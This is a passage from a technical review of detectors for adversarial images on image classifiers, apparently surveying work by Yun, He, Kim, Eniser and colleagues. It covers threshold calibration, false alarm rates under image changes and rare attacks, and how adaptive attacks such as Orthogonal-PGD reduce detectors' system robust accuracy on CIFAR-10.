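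The rule works because a new clean image is equally likely to take any place in the ranking, provided it comes from the same source as the calibration images. With 99 calibration images, the new one makes 100, so it has a 1% chance of scoring highest.

This guarantee is an average over all the calibration sets the developer might have drawn, and a particular set can give a threshold that is too low. If 2% of clean images score above some value, the chance that none of 99 calibration images does is 0.98⁹⁹, or about 14%. So about one in seven developers who calibrate with 99 images will get an FPR above 2% instead of 1%.

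The calibration images must also be separate from the detector's training images. RLT's networks probably reconstruct their training images better than new ones, so a threshold set on the training images would be too low.

Yun and colleagues tested the rule on CIFAR-10 with an α of 5%. They set aside 5,000 clean images for calibration, drew smaller sets from them 100 times, and measured the FPR on another 5,000:

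| Calibration images | Average FPR | Standard deviation | FPR exceeded by the worst 5% of sets |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 5.25% | 2.00 points | 8.32% |
| 250 | 5.04% | 1.17 | 7.04% |
| 500 | 5.50% | 0.89 | 7.12% |
| 1,000 | 5.31% | 0.59 | 6.20% |
| 2,500 | 5.51% | 0.25 | 5.76% |
| 5,000 | 5.58% | – | – |

With all 5,000 images, the measured FPR was 5.58%, with a 95% confidence interval of 4.98% to 6.25%. This is slightly above the target, but chance could explain the difference. The larger sets are less reliable than the table suggests, because they all come from the same 5,000 images and overlap heavily. For 2,500 newly collected images, the standard deviation would in theory be about 0.44 points instead of the 0.25 in the table.

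About 1,000 clean images are enough to set a threshold that keeps the false positive rate close to 5%. A target of 1% needs more images for the same relative precision, because only 1% of them determine the threshold.

### When the pictures change

The rule fails if the images in use differ from those used for calibration. Yun and colleagues altered the clean images in five ways and measured the FPR twice, first with the original threshold and then with a new one set on images altered in the same way:

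| Change to the clean images | FPR with the original threshold | FPR after recalibration |
|---|---|---|
| Brightness | 5.22% | 5.36% |
| Contrast | 4.68% | 4.50% |
| Blur | 6.46% | 5.04% |
| Pixelation | 78.78% | 4.88% |
| Random noise | 35.00% | 5.22% |

Even a small share of altered images can cause many false alarms. If one image in ten is pixelated and the false positive rate on the rest is 5%, the overall rate is 12.4%.

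A threshold set for a low FPR gives little protection against false alarms when images contain enough noise. In another test, Yun and colleagues added random noise to clean images and kept only those whose label stayed the same. Noise of up to 0.031 per value hardly affected the FPR. With noise of up to 0.125, a threshold set for an FPR of 1% flagged 12.4% of the images, and one set for 5% flagged 17.5%.

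If ordinary images score higher, the threshold has to rise, and the detector misses more attacks. The table doesn't show this effect, but a related test, which combined the largest amplification with LT, gives an idea of its size. A threshold set on cropped images alone caught 96.1% of attacks, but it also flagged 26.6% of flipped images and 22.3% of noisy ones. A threshold set on a mixture of all three reduced false alarms to between 4.3% and 5.6%, but caught only 88.4% of attacks.

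Kim and colleagues trained a random forest on 1,001 images to detect attacks from outputs alone. They cropped each image in three ways and recorded how the outputs of eight deepfake detectors changed, which gave 24 numbers per image. In the laboratory, the AUC was 0.981, and the forest flagged fewer than 0.5% of unattacked generated faces. However, they had similar trouble with JPEG compression.

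On the competition images, the false positive rate depended on the JPEG quality, which Kim and colleagues estimated from the visible blocks that compression leaves. The rate was 6.7% at a quality of 90 or more, 23.0% between 70 and 80, 87.2% below 50, and about 27% over all the images in this test. Compressing a real photograph changed the eight outputs in almost the same way as an attack did.

More training images of the same kind would probably not have helped, because the problem was a lack of variety. When Kim and colleagues tested a random forest on 400 attacked images and 400 compressed real ones, it had an AUC of 0.952. The 24 numbers evidently contain enough information to separate the two groups if the training set includes both.

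### When attacks are rare

When attacks are rare, most alarms can be false even if the threshold is well calibrated. If one image in 1,000 is attacked, a detector with a TPR of 98% and an FPR of 5% produces alarms of which only about 2% are real. For half of them to be real at the same TPR, the FPR would have to fall to about 0.1%. At that FPR, the calibration rule requires a minimum of about 1,000 clean images, and a dependable threshold requires several times as many.

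A stricter threshold also misses more attacks. In Yun and colleagues' test of RLT against FGSM on CIFAR-10, lowering the false positive rate from 5% to 1% reduced the share of attacks detected from 86.8% to 57.7%. If one image in 1,000 were an attack, the share of alarms triggered by attacks would rise only from 1.7% to 5.5%.

They also measured the accuracy of the classifier and the detector together. A clean image counts as correct if it gets the right label and triggers no alarm. An attacked image counts as correct if it triggers an alarm or gets the right label. Without the detector, accuracy was 92.49% on clean images and 25.75% on attacked ones. With the detector set to a false positive rate of 1%, accuracy was 91.77% on clean images and 71.43% on attacked ones.

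If one image in 1,000 is attacked, overall accuracy is 92.42% without the detector and 91.75% with it. The detector improves overall accuracy only if more than about one image in 65 is attacked. In this comparison, a false alarm counts as much as a successful attack, but the two are rarely equally harmful. If one image in 1,000 is attacked, the detector is worth using when a successful attack does at least 16 times as much harm as a false alarm.

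## Attackers who know about the detector

The layer gap is a side effect of attacks such as PGD, which aim for the wrong label without controlling how far the hidden layers' activations move. An attacker who knows that a detector reads those layers can try to keep the gap small or make the activations look normal. This is possible in principle, because an image close to a class boundary can change class without a large gap. Results against static attackers therefore show how well a detector recognises attacks that were not designed to evade it.

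Many earlier detectors that looked reliable against static attackers failed against adaptive ones, as Eniser and colleagues and Vashagh and Razavi-Far point out. *Learning to Verify* (2026) adds that detecting adversarial images can be as hard as classifying them correctly when the attacker knows everything about the detector. It recommends attacking each detector directly and reporting how often the attack succeeds, because a weak attack can make any detector look strong. This advice matters here because most available results come from developers testing their own detectors.

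### Counting successful attacks

An adaptive attacker has to cause an error and also avoid an alarm. Yun and colleagues measure this with system robust accuracy, which covers only images that the classifier labelled correctly before the attack:

system robust accuracy = 1 − (share of these images that the attack gets misclassified without an alarm)

Suppose an attacker alters 1,000 such images, the classifier mislabels 900 of them, and 600 of those trigger no alarm. The detector catches only a third of the errors, but system robust accuracy is 40% because it also counts the 100 images that the classifier still labels correctly.

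Like a TPR, this figure means little without the FPR. As a baseline, a detector that raises alarms at random, regardless of the image, would score at least 5% at an FPR of 5% and at least 50% at an FPR of 50%.

### Results on CIFAR-10

The classifier that Yun and colleagues used misclassified every image attacked with ordinary PGD at a limit of 8/255 (about 0.031). With RLT, which checks the hidden layers against one another and tests the stability of the output, the system handled 99.27% of the attacked images correctly at a false positive rate of 5%.

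They then used Orthogonal-PGD, an existing attack designed to test detectors. The table shows system robust accuracy for RLT and three other detectors: BEYOND, which relies on an external network; DLA, which trains a classifier on whole layers; and SID, which compares two classifiers.

| Detector | Limit 0.01, FPR 5% | Limit 8/255, FPR 5% | Limit 0.01, FPR 50% | Limit 8/255, FPR 50% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
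| RLT | 75.40% | 33.70% | 99.58% | 80.77% |
| BEYOND | 88.38% | 13.80% | 98.81% | 48.20% |
| DLA | 62.60% | 0% | 83.70% | 28.20% |
| SID | 6.90% | 0% | 23.40% | 1.60% |

At the larger limit and an FPR of 5%, the attack succeeded on about two thirds of the images with RLT and on all of them with DLA and SID. In the last column, all three rival detectors scored below the 50% that random alarms would achieve, so they rated most of the attacked images as less suspicious than a typical clean image.

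The comparison between RLT and BEYOND is less certain. The rivals' figures match those in *Be Your Own Neighborhood* (He, Yang and colleagues, 2022), which introduced BEYOND, so Yun and colleagues evidently copied them. He and colleagues list a ResNet-18 as their CIFAR-10 classifier, while Yun and colleagues used a ResNet-110, which could explain part of the difference in results.

RLT did worse when the attack targeted its combined score directly. At a limit of 8/255 and an FPR of 5%, its figure fell to between 20.72% and 23.39%, depending on the attack's settings. These are averages over five runs, and at the most damaging setting the standard deviation between runs was 8 points. A real attacker could try every setting several times and would need only one success per image, so RLT would probably do worse in practice. Yun and colleagues acknowledge that stronger attacks remain to be tested.

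At an FPR of 25%, RLT kept 44% to 54% under this attack. The reported figure for BEYOND is 19.45%, again below the 25% that random alarms would achieve.

It isn't clear how much RLT gains from combining its two tests. Under Orthogonal-PGD, at the larger limit and an FPR of 5%, either test alone kept about 17%, half as much as the two together. But under the direct attack, at an FPR of 50%, the reconstruction test (RT) kept 75.56% when the attack targeted it alone, the output test (LT) kept 46.48%, and the combination kept 68.53%. Here, adding LT to RT made the system easier to attack.

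How robust a detector appears depends heavily on the adaptive attack used to test it. He and colleagues first tested BEYOND against an adaptive attack they designed, and its AUC on CIFAR-100 stayed above 0.88. Under Orthogonal-PGD, its system robust accuracy on another dataset was 13.80%. The two results aren't directly comparable because they use different metrics and datasets, but the first gave no sign that the second would be so low.

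Yun and colleagues also ran SimBA, an attack that uses no gradients, to check that RLT doesn't merely make gradients uninformative. The classifier alone kept 5.54%, and the system with RLT kept 97.62% at an FPR of 5%. However, SimBA was a static attack that queried only the classifier, so this test can't show whether an attacker without gradients could learn to evade RLT by also querying the detector's score.

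### Adding an adversarially trained classifier

A detector can also protect a classifier that is already hard to fool. When Yun and colleagues combined RLT with an adversarially trained ResNet-110, the direct attack at 8/255 left between 93.32% and 93.57% at an FPR of 5%. They don't report how well that classifier does alone, so we can't tell how much RLT contributed. RLT's lead over BEYOND, which was large without adversarial training, almost disappeared with it. At an FPR of 25%, BEYOND kept 93.20% with an adversarially trained classifier, compared with 94.0% to 95.4% for RLT.

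Yun and colleagues do give separate figures for three other adversarially trained classifiers under an adaptive attack, though without stating the FPR:

| Classifier alone | Share of attacked images flagged | Classifier and detector together |
|---|---|---|
| 6.84% | 72.13% | 77.44% |
| 12.71% | 63.74% | 74.57% |
| 55.88% | 73.03% | 83.08% |

With the most robust of these classifiers, the detector added 27 points. It flagged 73% of all the attacked images but only about 62% of those that fooled the classifier, which are the ones that matter. All three combinations scored well below the 93% in the main test.

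Results from He and colleagues are another reason for caution. Under AutoAttack, four adversarially trained classifiers still classified 62% to 66% of all images correctly, or 70% to 72% of those they had classified correctly before the attack. Adding BEYOND raised the share of all images that survived the attack to between 81% and 84%. Even if every image misclassified before the attack counted as a failure, at most about 92% of the others survived. Yet He and colleagues report 94.50% for BEYOND with an adversarially trained classifier under Orthogonal-PGD.

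AutoAttack doesn't account for BEYOND. An attacker who knows about BEYOND can still use AutoAttack, so the best adaptive attack must do at least as much damage. Unless the Orthogonal-PGD test used a more robust classifier, that attack was too weak to show what an informed attacker could achieve. The 93% for RLT may be too high for the same reason.

### Two goals that pull against each other

Detector developers argue that such attacks should be difficult. To fool the classifier, the attacker must move the last layers towards the wrong class. To pass RT as well, the attacker must make the earlier layers match what the last hidden layer implies, which is hard to do with tiny changes to the pixels. He et al. argue similarly that BEYOND's two checks conflict, because the attacker needs a large perturbation to change the labels of many altered copies but a small one to keep the image's representation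 close to theirs.

Yun and colleagues measured the conflict by comparing gradients. For each goal, the gradient gives the direction of pixel change that advances it fastest. A negative cosine between two gradients means that the goals conflict, and −1 that they are exactly opposed. The table gives the median cosines for 1,000 clean images and 1,000 images that PGD had altered successfully:

| Pair of goals | Clean images | PGD images |
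|---|---|---|
| Fool the classifier and pass RT | −0.031 | −0.762 |
| Fool the classifier and pass LT | −0.070 | 0.088 |
| Pass RT and pass LT | 0.021 | −0.053 |

On the PGD images, fooling the classifier conflicted with passing RT in 99.8% of cases. The median cosine of −0.762 can't be explained by chance, because two random directions in the 3,072-dimensional space of CIFAR-10 images usually have a cosine within about 0.04 of zero. He and colleagues have weaker evidence of a conflict in BEYOND. In one set of tests, its two checks produced gradients with opposite signs at 49% to 56% of pixels, but unrelated gradients would also do so at about half of them.

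The conflict makes an attack on RT harder but not impossible. A cosine of −0.762 corresponds to an angle of about 140 degrees, so some changes still advance both goals. The best compromise advances each goal about a third as fast as a change devoted to that goal alone. An attacker may be able to compensate with more computation or a larger perturbation.

The measurement was also made on images from an attacker who ignored the detector. An adaptive attacker starts from the clean image, where the median cosine is close to zero, and may never reach images where the conflict is strong. LT adds little resistance, since its gradient did not consistently conflict with fooling the classifier.

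The results at different perturbation limits fit this account. A tight limit leaves the attacker little room for compromise, and RLT's accuracy was 75.40% at 0.01 but only 33.70% at 8/255. BEYOND's accuracy fell even more steeply, and He and colleagues acknowledge that large enough perturbations get past it. Some of the accuracy at 0.01 may come from attacks that failed to fool the classifier, because system robust accuracy counts those as successes for the defence.

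### Choosing a detector at random

Eniser and colleagues propose a different protection for RAID, which trains a random forest on the activations of 64 neurons. Their pooled version, P-RAID, trains many forests, each on its own random selection of neurons, and picks one at random for every image. Even an attacker who knows every forest can't know which one will be used on a given image.

They argue that tailoring an attack to the whole pool is infeasible, for three reasons. The pool can be as large as the defender likes. An image that evades one forest may not evade another that reads different neurons. The pool can also mix several types of classifier.

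The RAID paper tested whether pooling makes detection worse against static attackers. With 32 forests, the AUC differed from that of a single forest in only three of 18 comparisons, each time by 0.01, so pooling barely reduces accuracy. The paper did not test either version of RAID against an adaptive attack, and it describes the added protection as a "theoretical benefit". It did simulate an adaptive attacker against mMutant, a rival detector, and RAID did better on those images, but the attack wasn't designed to evade RAID.

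The argument about different neurons is weaker than it looks, because all the forests take their inputs from the same network. On MNIST, RAID chooses each forest's 64 neurons from only 160, so two forests share about 26 on average. On CIFAR-10, they share about four, but different neurons can still respond to the same change in the image. An attacker who kept most of the network's activations close to normal could evade most of the forests at once, however many there were.

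Random choice also protects less well if the attacker can try again. Suppose an adversarial image evades 24 of the 32 forests. It has a 75% chance of getting through on the first attempt, and about a 94% chance of getting through at least once in two attempts. Adding more forests doesn't help if the image evades three quarters of those as well. P-RAID's security therefore depends on what fraction of the forests a single image can evade, which Eniser and colleagues didn't measure.
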